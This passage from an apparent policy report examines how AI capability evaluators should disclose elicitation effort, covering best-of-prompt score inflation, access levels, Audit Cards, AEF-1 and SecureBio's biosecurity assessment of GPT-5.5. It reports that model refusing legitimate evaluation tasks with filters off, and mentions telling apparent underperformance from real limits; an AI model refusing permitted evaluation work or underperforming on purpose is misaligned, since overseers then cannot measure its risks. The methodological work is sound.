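The number of variants matters most when evaluators tune and report on the same items. Suppose a test has 25 items and a model has the same true success rate, 40 percent, with each of 12 prompts. The measured scores will still vary around 40 percent by chance, typically by about 10 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.4 × 0.6 / 25)).

The evaluators try all 12 prompts and report the highest score. If the errors are independent and roughly normally distributed, the highest of 12 scores averages 1.63 standard errors above the true rate. The expected result is therefore 40 + 1.63 × 9.8, or about 56 percent. The extra 16 points come entirely from picking the luckiest prompt.

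The same calculation for other cases shows how the effect grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of items:

| Equally good prompts tried | Expected best score, 25 items | Expected best score, 250 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 48% | 43% |
| 12 | 56% | 45% |
| 40 | 61% | 47% |

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for the 39 prompts that the evaluators discarded. A score of 61 percent on 25 items has a 95 percent interval from about 42 to 80 percent, which excludes the true rate of 40 percent. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* quotes a related warning from the NIST draft that statistical analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format.

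The errors would probably not be independent, because every prompt faces the same items. If the 25 items are unusually easy, all 12 scores rise together, and choosing the highest adds nothing to that shared increase. If half of the variance is shared in this way, the gain from selection is multiplied by √0.5, falling from 16 points to about 11, and the expected best score is 51 percent. An error of about 11 points is still large for a test that might decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

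Real differences between set-ups can be just as large. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. A reader therefore can't tell from the size of a 16-point gain on a small test whether the evaluators found a better set-up or got lucky.

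A held-out set removes the inflation. If the evaluators choose a prompt on one set of items and then run it once on 25 new ones, the expected score returns to 40 percent. Readers no longer need the number of prompts to correct for luck, but they still need it to judge how close a low score is to the model's limit. Twelve minor rewordings reveal little about that limit, so the count is much more useful if the report includes a line on what each attempt changed.

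### Keeping a record and publishing it

An evaluator could fully follow the Network's rules on logging without publishing any of the log. The Network asks evaluators to "document" each iteration and "maintain clear records" of discarded settings, but it uses the word "report" for other things, such as the level of reasoning effort and the uncertainty in the results. The Network hopes others will assess whether the test was fair, which implies that someone outside the team will see the records, but it doesn't specify who.

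UK AISI's earlier *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* comes closer to a duty to publish. It says Network members agreed, after a meeting in San Diego in 2025, that a report should describe each evaluation separately, including "what capability elicitation was undertaken". An evaluator could satisfy this with either a full list of attempts or a single sentence about the final prompt.

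Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) addressed publication directly in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a contribution to a series by Network members. The paper proposes that evaluators disclose as much as they safely can. At minimum, they should report the evaluation's purpose and method, the model tested and its settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest. The list does not include discarded prompts and scaffolds, although an evaluator who followed the paper's general preference for openness might report them too.

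| Guidance | What evaluators should record | What they should report |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2024 | Descriptions of failed test runs; no log of development work | Those descriptions, any warning signs, and declarations that they know of no easy large improvement |
| AISI protocol | Positive and negative results, in a consistent format | Results to colleagues; no stated duty to publish |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Protocol settings and results | Evaluation details and data, with qualified claims; transcripts as an emerging practice |
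| Network, July 2026 | Every change with its reason and effect; discarded settings; full logs | Purpose, reasoning effort and uncertainty; no stated duty to publish the log |
| ISED | No separate rules for record-keeping | Purpose, method, settings, limitations and conflicts of interest |

The guidance with the strictest requirements for recording what was tried is therefore vague about who should see the record, and the guidance on publication mostly covers the final set-up. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a log of successful jailbreaks would help attackers, and ISED advises against making such methods public. That concern hardly applies to a count of attempts, or to the scores from a dozen harmless rewordings of a question.

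### The objection from cost

Small evaluators may lack the money and staff to do all this. The Network accepts that third-party evaluators may have to prioritise, but leaves open which practices should come first. Members had raised the same question in San Diego and specifically mentioned elicitation. NIST asked for comments on the relative importance of its practices, and on which were established and which were only emerging. There is no agreed ranking yet. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a paper on reporting, gathers proposed practices from earlier work so that experts can assess them later through a Delphi process, which uses repeated rounds of questions to look for agreement.

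Much of the expense comes from the search. Comparing 12 prompts on 72 questions takes 864 attempts, while running a 100-question benchmark once takes 100. Agentic tests can be far more expensive. Trying 12 scaffolds once each on a task with a budget of 100 million tokens could use 1.2 billion tokens before the final run. The evaluator may also want to spend that money on repeated runs. The Princeton researchers argue that running each task several times should be a basic requirement, and they used five runs per task themselves, but an evaluator could try five different prompts once each for the same price.

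Using a held-out set keeps the score from being inflated, but also makes it much less precise. At a true rate of 40 percent, a score from all 100 questions would have a standard error of about 5 points. Keeping only 25 for the final result doubles that to about 10. An evaluator who wants both precision and a fair test needs more questions, and good questions on dangerous subjects are expensive to write.

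Keeping the record takes little time by comparison. Evaluation software such as Inspect and Moonshot already logs results, so the evaluator mainly has to label the runs and write a line or two about each change. For 12 prompts, that might take an hour. Writing the entries during the work is much easier than reconstructing them when a regulator or customer asks.

The discarded runs may even save money, because the evaluator has already paid for them. The Princeton researchers found that AI agents can fail when someone rewords an instruction, and they want evaluators to measure this by testing versions of an instruction that have the same meaning. If some of the 12 prompts are such rewordings, their scores already give a rough measure of how sensitive the model is to phrasing.

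Limited resources are therefore a better argument against requiring every evaluator to run a long search or hold out a large set of items than against asking them to record what they tried. A small team with only 25 items might have good reason not to split them. It could still write that it tried 12 prompts on all 25 and reported the best score, and readers would then know that the 56 percent might be too high.

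## Describing the evaluators: access, time and expertise

A log of discarded prompts doesn't show what else the testers could have tried. When an outside organisation tests a model, the developer decides which version it gets, how many requests it can send and when its access ends. The organisation might stop after three prompts because nobody on its team had a better idea or because its access ended.

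NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, defines an evaluation result as the performance of a specified system under a specified procedure (NTI, 2026). The definition comes from its plan for a working group on biological evaluations, which counts the evaluator's access and resources as part of the procedure. Under this definition, two teams that put the same questions to the same model have run different tests if one had much better access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that outside assessors' results are hard to compare because the assessors have no common technical standards for designing their tests.

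### The questions in Audit Cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed list of what evaluators should disclose about themselves. An audit card is a structured account of an evaluation's circumstances, either as a separate document or as part of a model report. The template covers six features: who the auditors are, what they evaluate, how they do it, their access and resources, the integrity of the process (including payment and conflicts of interest), and how others review the work. For all six, auditors should also explain their choices, assumptions and limitations.

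The researchers based the template on 25 earlier works about AI evaluation and auditing, and refined it through interviews with experts. Ten of those works made a central argument for reporting auditors' access or resources, two made a minor one, and 13 didn't mention it. Only four recommended reporting how much compute the auditors had, so the template goes well beyond most of those works on this point.

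The checklist that accompanies the template contains these items on access, resources and expertise, in condensed form:

| Topic | What auditors should report |
|---|---|
| Level of access | Whether access was black-box, grey-box or white-box; which documents they received, such as training data or earlier test results; anything the developer put off limits |
| Resources | Compute; the time allowed and whether it was enough; the number of auditors and their time commitment; specialised tools; whether resources covered all the planned work; constraints that limited its scope or depth |
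| Expertise | Relevant subject knowledge; experience of evaluating similar systems; familiarity with the technology under test; accreditations; training for this evaluation |

With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access gives the evaluator access to the model's internal workings, and grey-box access is between the two.

The audit card items on auditors' time and expertise fill gaps left by STREAM, but Staufer and colleagues told their interviewees that elicitation techniques were outside the cards' scope. The checklist covers which scaffold and tools the auditors used, but not how many they tried. It also doesn't separate time spent on elicitation from other work, so a team could truthfully report 400 hours even if it spent 380 of them writing the questions.

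Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and early 2025, giving each feature zero for no information, one for minimal information and two for comprehensive information. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the auditors evaluated and 1.15 on how they did it, but 0.75 on who the auditors were and only 0.35 on their access and resources. Twelve reports gave some information on the auditors' expertise. Seven specified any of the auditors' resources, and none of those scored two. The researchers judged only how thorough the reporting was, so an evaluator with poor access could have scored well by describing that access thoroughly.

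One interviewee, who develops evaluations at an AI company, thought that writers leave such details out of reports partly because they are short of time and partly because they believe the technical details are enough to show quality. The interviewee added that time and other resources are hard to measure when the work is chaotic. There was also little outside pressure to measure them, since only two of the 21 laws, company policies and other frameworks that the researchers examined required or recommended that reports disclose auditors' access and resources.

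### Levels of access

"Black-box" is a crude label because it covers both a member of the public using a finished product and an evaluator who can switch off its filters. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a finer scale. They separate access to the model, information about it and time to test it, then combine the three into Access Levels 1 to 3. They intend the levels to clarify the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice.

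| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release; versions from different points in training; a version without refusal training; the model's raw reasoning; the option to turn filters off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over sampling; the probability of each output token; the filters' responses | A full view of the model's internal state; fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator sets; direct access to the filters |
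| Developer's own tests | Brief assertions, for instance about conflicting results or elicitation techniques | A detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Deployed set-up | System prompt, tools and permissions | Sampling settings and non-public tool configurations | Design of the scaffold |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No minimum beyond Level 1 | More than 20 business days |

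Several of these items directly affect elicitation. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses. With token probabilities, an evaluator can estimate how often a model would answer correctly without sampling hundreds of answers, so a team with little time can get a more precise result. If the developer describes its own elicitation techniques, the evaluator needn't spend time rediscovering them.

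The levels work less well for time. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build their own scaffolds or rerun failed tests, and that 20 business days makes such work possible. Yet they say Level 1 leaves too little time for it, even though Levels 1 and 2 have the same 20-day minimum. Evaluators have often had far less time than that. According to the paper, outside testers had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no leading company appeared to have given anyone more than 20 business days.

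The paper also assumes that the number of staff stays constant, so that longer access means more expert hours. That is reasonable when comparing two schedules for one team, but not when comparing different teams. Five people working for six days do 30 person-days of work, which is more than one person does in 20 days.

Charnock and colleagues note that a developer can offer different levels of access, information and time. A report that gives only an overall level could therefore mislead its readers. If an evaluator could fine-tune the model but had only five days, calling this "Level 2 access" would hide the main weakness of the test. The scale is more useful as a list of items that the evaluator marks as provided or withheld.

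### AEF-1 and SecureBio's principles

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. Its launch in San Diego had speakers from METR, RAND and SecureBio, among others. The programme in Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* promised a new standard for independent evaluations, presumably AEF-1 (2025).

Charnock and colleagues quote AEF-1 as setting "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations, including "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access required therefore depends on what is being evaluated. The standard recommends that evaluators receive system prompts, the developer's existing test results, and information about the system's training and vulnerabilities, where these are relevant. It also recommends letting evaluators fine-tune the model if its users will be able to.

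These provisions concern dealings between the developer and the evaluator, which the public may never see. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it meets the standard. The table separates its commitments about the working relationship from those about publication. Other members might meet AEF-1 differently.

| Area | In the working relationship | In the public report |
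|---|---|---|
| Access | Test versions close to the one users will get; also request versions without safety filters or safety training | The configurations available for each evaluation and the dates of access; a statement if access was insufficient |
| Conflicts of interest | Accept no funding that depends on the results; allow no developer to control the work | Funding, or the lack of it, and other potential conflicts |
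| Autonomy | Choose the methods; control the analysis and the write-up; show the developer the report in advance | No separate item |
| Sensitive information | Withhold hazardous details and protected intellectual property; refuse redactions that would hide unfavourable findings | Whether redactions materially affect the conclusions |

The commitments about the evaluators' relationship with the developer help readers trust that the developer didn't write the conclusions. They show less about how hard the evaluators worked. For example, SecureBio promises to request a version of the model without safety training, but its list of disclosures doesn't include requests that the developer turned down. A reader would have to infer a refusal from the configurations in the report.

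The commitment to mention insufficient access also depends on the evaluator's own judgement. If a report does not mention it, the evaluator may have considered its access carefully and found it sufficient, or may not have realised what better access would have revealed. SecureBio does promise to explain how any shortage of access or time is likely to have affected its view of the risk, which would help readers more than just admitting the shortage.

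Beyond AEF-1, SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on its other tasks. A model that does much worse on the private tasks may have seen the others in training. If the evaluators also use the private tasks to choose prompts, however, those tasks don't protect against over-tuned prompts as the held-out sets in the International Network's guidance do.

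### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

SecureBio's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gives more information about the testers than most of the reports Staufer and colleagues graded. SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the OpenAI API's filter for biological content turned off. That is six weekdays, less than a third of the minimum in Charnock and colleagues' Level 1.

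The evaluators ran question-and-answer tests, agentic tasks and open-ended conversations. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory work, the later checkpoint scored 52.0 percent and outscored every human expert who had taken the test. It refused none of the questions. A better prompt might have produced a higher score, but the result already shows considerable knowledge.

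The agentic results are much harder to interpret because the model often refused to help, even with the filter off. It fully or partly refused 23 percent of attempts at one task in ABC-Bench, a set of computer-based biology tasks. On ABLE, which tests whether a model can use specialised biological software, refusals were common on most of the nine tasks and occurred in every run of one task. SecureBio concluded that it could learn little from the few runs without refusals.

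The refusals show that the model's safety training still affected the results, though readers could easily take "filter disabled" to mean that all safeguards were off. A version without that training might have resolved the uncertainty, but the report doesn't appear to mention whether SecureBio asked for one.

Disclosing the filter's status did prevent one bad comparison. On a set of 542 prompts that measures whether models refuse the right requests, the checkpoint refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 was tested with its filters on. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how accurately the new model would refuse harmful requests once released.

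Set against the five fields of elicitation effort, the report looks like this:

| Field | What SecureBio discloses | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| People's time | About 22 hours of conversations with the model, shared among three experts | Hours spent on the automated tests |
| Compute | The reasoning setting for the question-and-answer tests | Tokens used, token limits and cost |
| Iterations | Ten or more runs on most tests | The number of prompts, scaffolds and settings tried |
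| Access | Dates, the two checkpoints and the disabled filter | Rate limits, fine-tuning and whether evaluators could see the model's raw reasoning |
| Expertise | Doctorates, 36 combined years of laboratory work and areas of specialism | Experience in elicitation, and who ran the automated tests |

The 22 hours come to about seven per expert and cover only the conversations, so they do not show how much effort went into obtaining the 52.0 percent or the agentic scores. SecureBio acknowledges that it did not focus on jailbreaking in that work and remains uncertain whether a determined user could get past the safeguards.

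The report does not appear to mention funding either. SecureBio promises to disclose funding in every public report, but its published principles may be more recent than the GPT-5.5 report, because they refer to a later assessment, of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What "two weeks' access" leaves out

Suppose Evaluators A and B test the same model and each report "two weeks' access". Their test has 50 long tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens each, so one complete run could use 500 million tokens. The developer's rate limit, which caps how much text an evaluator can process in a given time, is two million tokens a minute for A and only 50,000 for B.

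| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | 2 million tokens a minute | 50,000 tokens a minute |
| Time for one complete run | About 4 hours | About 7 days |
| Most complete runs in 14 days | 80 | 2 |

If nothing breaks, B has just enough time to run the test twice, once to find faults in the set-up and once for the final score. A could try dozens of set-ups. In practice neither team would run the model day and night, but A's limit would still be 40 times as high.

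B could reduce the budget to one million tokens per task and complete 20 runs. That would leave room to improve the prompt, but the model might fail tasks it could solve with more tokens. AISI found cyber tasks that models solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens. Whichever way B uses the allowance, its score is more likely than A's to understate what the model can do.

B also can't see the model's reasoning. When the model gives up on a task after a few steps, A can read the reasoning to check whether the model misread the instructions, mistook the task for a forbidden one or didn't know how to continue. Charnock and colleagues note that this access helps evaluators tell refusals and apparent underperformance from real limits in the model's ability. To find out, B would have to change the instructions and rerun the task, and it has almost no runs to spare.

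The existing labels don't capture this difference well. Both evaluators have black-box access, and both fall short of Level 1, B because it lacks the raw reasoning and A because two weeks contain only ten business days. None of the three levels covers rate limits. Charnock and colleagues mention them only for tests on models already on sale, where they may prevent evaluators from collecting enough data for statistically significant results. The Audit Cards checklist would reveal both of B's handicaps if B answered fully, since it includes questions about restrictions on access and about constraints that limited the work. But those questions are optional, and the one about constraints comes last in a list ordered from most to least important.

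B could make the phrase informative in a few lines. It might disclose that two people worked on one checkpoint for ten weekdays, about 150 hours in all, and used 600 million tokens under a limit of 50,000 a minute. It could add that the filters were off but the refusal training remained, that the developer didn't allow fine-tuning and turned down a request to see the reasoning, and that the team dropped three of its eight planned tests.

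The total number of tokens is especially useful because, unlike a stated rate limit, it reflects outages and late starts. Readers need the limit as well, because a low total might only mean that the evaluators chose to do little. Similarly, the declined request shows whether the evaluator overlooked a method or the developer ruled it out.

### Credentials and skill at elicitation

Subject knowledge clearly helped in the GPT-5.5 assessment. One checkpoint proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished study, and only someone who knew the study could have recognised the match. The experts also caught the model misreading a paper and defending its mistake.

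Getting a model to complete a long task on a computer takes other skills. In ABC-Bench, SecureBio's reviewers found that the checkpoint reasoned well about biology but sometimes made simple errors with its tools, such as submitting a Python script with faulty indentation. A programmer used to building scaffolds might add an automatic check that returns the script to the model for correction. Under METR's guidelines, the indentation error would probably count as a spurious failure, which evaluators should fix. SecureBio doesn't disclose whether anyone tried to fix it, and readers can't infer this from 36 years of laboratory experience.

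A combined total is imprecise even as a measure of laboratory experience. A total of 36 years could describe three people with 12 years each, or one person with 30 years and two with three years each.

Existing proposals give elicitation skill little attention. Staufer and colleagues put subject expertise first in their list of questions about auditors, ahead of experience in evaluating similar systems, although such experience is better evidence that someone can draw out a model's abilities. Their interviewees reported that people mostly judge evaluators informally, by reputation and impressions of their work. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments of leading models should disclose, including the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results, but not the evaluators' skills.

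Reports could at least list evaluators and their hours by role. "Three virologists, 22 hours; two engineers, 90 hours on prompts and scaffolds" would be far more informative than a combined total. Such a breakdown need not identify anyone, and Staufer and colleagues accept anonymous, aggregated details about auditors' backgrounds.

An evaluator's track record would be better evidence of expertise than a job title. If an evaluator once reported a score of 40 percent and a second team, with the same model and budget, could reach only 43, the first team was evidently skilled. If the second team reached 80, the first team's credentials would count for little. Evaluators can also test their procedure on a positive control, a model already known to have the ability in question. If the procedure fails to reveal the ability in that model, a low score for a new model means very little. Passing this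 test is weaker evidence about the procedure than failing it, because a procedure that suits an older model may not suit the new one.

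## Checklists for academic papers and structured evaluation cards

SecureBio disclosed its experts' 22 hours with GPT-5.5 in the prose of its report. A reader comparing that figure with another evaluator's would have to search both reports, and the other might not include one. Researchers have proposed two ways to make disclosures more uniform. Authors can work through a checklist, so that every paper covers the same points in its own words. Or they can enter results in a record with fixed fields, such as "temperature" or "evaluator", so that software can read and compare results across thousands of models.

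### Forerunners in machine learning

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) cites two forerunners. One is the reproducibility checklist associated with the 2019 programme at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The other is *Show Your Work* (2019), in which Jesse Dodge and colleagues called on researchers to report their tuning budget alongside their best score.

A tuning budget is the amount of work spent adjusting a model's settings before the final test. Two methods can get the same score with very different tuning budgets, just as two developers can get the same score when one tried a single scaffold and the other tried forty. The idea of disclosing effort predates most of the models in this field.

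Later checklists were more specialised. The 2024 REFORMS checklist has 32 items for scientific research that uses machine learning. A 2025 checklist for software engineering has eight items for studies that use a language model as a research tool. Neither was written for the most common kind of academic capability test, in which researchers measure how well an off-the-shelf model does a task in medicine, law or teaching.

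### The 13 items of VERSIO-AI

David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor propose a checklist for such tests in *Frontier Lag*. They call it VERSIO-AI, and version 1.2 is a candidate specification with a 60-day period for public comment. Its items, in condensed form, are:

| Item | What authors disclose | Core 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The exact model version, using the provider's own identifier | Yes |
| 2 | The provider and the method of access | |
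| 3 | The dates of access or evaluation | |
| 4 | The model's tier within its family, and why they chose that tier | |
| 5 | Whether their claims concern the frontier, deployed models or a single tier, consistently with item 1 | Yes |
| 6 | Whether there was a comparator, with its type and version | |
| 7 | Whether reasoning was on, if the model has a reasoning mode | Yes |
| 8 | The reasoning effort or thinking budget, if applicable | |
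| 9 | Tools and retrieval of outside information | |
| 10 | The scaffold, agent framework and any multi-turn structure | |
| 11 | The prompting strategy | |
| 12 | Sampling parameters and the number of runs per test item | |
| 13 | Whether the conclusions match the evidence, with caveats suited to a positive or negative finding | |

Under the proposal, journals could reject a paper without review if it failed any of the Core 3. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that these disclosures would add about 500 characters to most papers. An author might write, "We tested gpt-5.4-mini with reasoning off. Our conclusions apply to small, inexpensive models and not to the most capable ones." A paper that tested gpt-5.4-mini but presented the result as a finding about the best AI available would fail Item 5.

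The rejection rule isn't settled. The separate VERSIO-AI specification and the template for journals' submission sites reject papers that omit the model version (item 1) or the evaluation date (item 3). A paper with no date could therefore fail under this rule but pass under the other, and *Frontier Lag* acknowledges that its authors have yet to reconcile the two. Neither rule would reject a paper for omitting its prompts, tools or scaffold.

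Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI mainly as an extension to existing reporting guidelines, because they would prefer most authors not to need a separate document. Medical researchers already have several such guidelines for AI: CONSORT-AI for clinical trials, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols, TRIPOD-LLM for prediction models, DECIDE-AI for early trials of decision support, and STARD-AI for diagnostic accuracy. VERSIO-AI would add seven fields to these: the model snapshot, evaluation date, reasoning mode, tools, scaffold, prompting strategy and sampling parameters. A team running a clinical trial would follow CONSORT-AI and fill in the extra fields, while a team that gave a chatbot 200 exam questions would use VERSIO-AI alone, since none of the five guidelines covers that kind of study. The arrangement depends on the committees behind the guidelines, who would judge whether the extension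 suits their purposes.

### What academic papers disclose

To find out how much papers already disclose, Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for records from January 2022 to April 2026. They found 112,303 candidates and kept 18,574 that tested at least one named language model on an applied task and gave a quantitative result. A DeepSeek model extracted the details from the abstracts and also read the full text of the 4,766 papers with a PDF that software could retrieve and read.

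| Disclosure | Where | Share of applicable papers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | Full text | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on | Full text | 21.2% (111 of 524) |
| Evaluation date | Full text | 18.4% (877 of 4,757) |
| Tool use | Full text | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied to the model | Full text | 1.2% (36 of 3,052) |
| Whether reasoning was on | Abstract | 2.2% (23 of 1,044) |

The low figure for abstracts is less worrying than it looks, since abstracts have little room for settings. It also comes from a different set of papers, and the lookup behind it didn't classify GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro as reasoning models. The full-text figure is more serious, because nearly four in five papers on reasoning models don't report anywhere whether the model was allowed to reason.

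*Frontier Lag* justifies making reasoning mode the only compulsory elicitation item in the Core 3 by noting that most recent papers omit it, but the audit found that far more papers omit tool use.

Medicine has the most reporting guidelines of the fields in the audit, and 28 percent of its papers gave an evaluation date, compared with 5 percent in coding. But 2.4 percent of coding papers disclosed every applicable setting, compared with 1.3 percent of medical papers. None of the 705 education papers or 84 law papers did. Medical authors may have learned from checklists to record dates without learning which language model settings matter. Across all fields, full disclosure rose from 0.6 percent of papers published in 2023 to 3 percent of those from 2026.

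The missing dates also made the audit's results less certain. Gringras and Salahshoor wanted to measure how far each paper's best model lagged behind the strongest one available at the time of testing. Where a paper gave no test date, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. On that assumption, the median model was 10.45 points behind on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, nearly a full generation. The gap was 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and 3.83 if they assumed a year. Stating the test date in each paper would have removed most of this uncertainty.

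The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The full texts came disproportionately from medicine and education, and the keyword search probably caught only about 60 percent of the eligible papers in two large topic areas. Two people checked the DeepSeek model's work on a sample of a few hundred papers, because checking all of them by hand would have cost too much. These weaknesses are unlikely to turn 18 percent into a majority.

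The most important limit is that Gringras and Salahshoor's figures measure how often a reader can work out what was tested, not how often the results are correct. Researchers who don't report the reasoning mode may still have tested the model with reasoning on, and their result may be sound. Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the experiments, and they don't claim that any particular finding is wrong or that a better set-up would reverse it. They decided in advance not to name any paper as a bad example.

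Full disclosure doesn't show that the elicitation was good either. The audit recorded whether a paper described its prompting strategy, so a poor strategy counted as much as an excellent one. To illustrate how much elicitation could matter, *Frontier Lag* applies nine successive downgrades to Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Verified, lowering it from 80.8 percent to 9.9 percent. The result is only illustrative. Three of the nine steps come from direct comparisons on the benchmark, but each of those also changes the model, and the other six steps are estimates.

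### Three kinds of card

Three structured records have confusingly similar names. An EvalCard (November 2025) summarises one model's results. An Eval Factsheet (December 2025) describes one evaluation, regardless of which models are tested. Evaluation Cards (June 2026) is an online system that combines information about models, benchmarks and individual results. All three differ from Audit Cards, which mainly describe the evaluators and the circumstances of an audit.

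*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a card meant to be quick to write, because many developers release models faster than they can document them. The card lists the kinds of input and output tested and the languages tested. It has a row for each benchmark, giving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, the metric, and the scores with zero-shot prompting (no worked examples in the prompt) and with any alternative prompting. The card also has space for safety results and footnotes. A revised version adds a section for third-party risk assessments.

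The two prompting columns are the part that bears on elicitation. If a developer filled in both, a reader could see how much a better prompt helped. Dhar and colleagues tried to complete cards for three existing models from public documents, and the columns mostly defeated them. They give no overall completion rate, but it is easy to count the entries on the three cards:

| Model | Capability benchmarks | With a named metric | With scores in both prompting columns |
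|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

Even for OLMo 2, whose column is complete, the team often had to look up the metric in the benchmark's original paper or on its website. Three models are too few to support a general rate. The cards were also harder to complete because outsiders were filling them in long after the developers had run the tests. A developer completing the card at release would presumably know which prompt it had used.

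Bordes and colleagues designed the Eval Factsheet to document the evaluation itself. It has 27 questions, some mandatory and some recommended, in five groups: who made the evaluation and when, what it measures, what data it contains, how it works, and how reliable it is. Readers judging elicitation would be helped by the answers about the testing protocol, whether there is a held-out test set, what access to the model the evaluation requires, and whether anyone has checked how sensitive scores are to the wording of the prompt. In the sample factsheet for HumanEval, a coding benchmark, Bordes and colleagues warn that prompt formatting changes performance by 10 percent.

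That warning is useful to anyone who runs HumanEval. But one factsheet can serve for every model tested on the benchmark, so it isn't suited to recording how hard a team worked on a particular model. If one developer tries 40 prompts on HumanEval and another tries one, both can cite the same factsheet. Bordes and colleagues give three completed examples of the format but don't report a completion rate.

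### Evaluation Cards and their blank fields

*Evaluation Cards* aims to reduce the work of filling in forms, which discourages people from using them. Its software combines public information from leaderboards, evaluation logs and automatically generated benchmark descriptions into one record. The researchers based the framework on 52 papers and refined the system after interviewing evaluators, engineers and policy staff. They have applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 in the paper's main text).

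Each score has a place in a hierarchy, which prevents some false comparisons. For instance, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH is its accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-question version, as published by the company Artificial Analysis. A score of 0.95 on another part of MATH wouldn't be comparable, though a leaderboard might list both under the same name.

For each result, the system checks whether the record contains the minimum someone would need to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks this means the temperature and the token limit. Agentic tests also need the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. The minimum is very low, and hardly any results meet it:

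| What the system measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Results lacking at least one minimum field | 96.5% |
| Results with no token limit | 95.6% |
| Results with no temperature | 93.9% |
| Agentic results with no evaluation plan or run limits | 100% |
| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation, over 28 fields | 10.7% |

For 180 model-benchmark pairs, both the developer and a third party had reported a score. The third parties' records contained an average of 16.6 percent of the minimum fields, and the developers' records contained none.

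Some of these blanks, which *Evaluation Cards* treats as gaps in the public record, may instead be gaps in what the software collected. A leaderboard entry can lack the temperature even if the evaluator published it in a paper, just as OLMo 2's metrics existed but were scattered across other documents. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching automatically generated description, which must account for part of the 10.7 percent. Even so, a reader who sees the score on a leaderboard is missing the same information.

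### Time and attempts

None of the four proposals has a field for the hours people spent on elicitation, or for the number of set-ups they tried. The fields describe the final set-up, with a few that come near to effort:

| Proposal | What it covers of the final set-up | Nearest it comes to effort |
|---|---|---|
| VERSIO-AI | Version, reasoning, tools, scaffold, prompting and sampling | Runs per test item; thinking budget |
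| EvalCards | Benchmark, metric and prompting | Scores under two kinds of prompting |
| Eval Factsheets | The evaluation's protocol and the access it requires | Checks of how sensitive scores are to prompts and settings |
| Evaluation Cards | Temperature, token limit and prompt template; harness, plan and limits for agents | A link to a preregistration |

This holds for the fields named in the main text of Evaluation Cards. It also holds for the Eval Factsheets questions as Bordes and colleagues describe them, though a diligent author could put a count in a free-text answer. In their sample factsheet for MT-Bench, a test in which one model judges other models' conversations, they mention that the judgements were stable across three versions of the judge's prompt.

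The runs in VERSIO-AI's item 12 are repeats of the final set-up, as in STREAM's criterion on repeated runs, not the attempts made to find that set-up. A team that tried 60 prompts and then ran the best one ten times would report ten runs.

The fields cover compute slightly better, because they include thinking budgets and token limits, which cap what the model may use in the final run. None of them covers the compute spent on the search. Dhar and colleagues say later versions of their card might include compute cost, but they don't specify whether that would cover the final run or all the work before it.

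Evaluation Cards deliberately leaves out details of process. Its framework has headings for pilot runs, preregistration and changes made during a test, but it provides fields only for items likely to appear in published documents, because forms that require other information have rarely been adopted. It leaves decisions about process to a linked preregistration, but the field for that link is empty for every benchmark in the collection. Preregistration would be an incomplete substitute anyway, because a team can state in advance that it will try up to 20 prompts, but only a record made afterwards can show that it stopped at six.

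Software can collect temperatures and token limits from thousands of sources with little work from the people who ran the tests, but it can't collect numbers that nobody published. This is the main weakness of collecting disclosures automatically. A checklist can bring out unpublished information, though busy authors have to supply it. Since hardly anyone currently publishes hours or attempts, a checklist is the better way to start.

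### Whether fixed fields help or get filled with boilerplate

Missing information is easier to notice in fixed fields than in prose. Few readers of a ten-page methods section notice that it never gives a token limit. The 96.5 percent figure exists only because software could check every record for the same entries.

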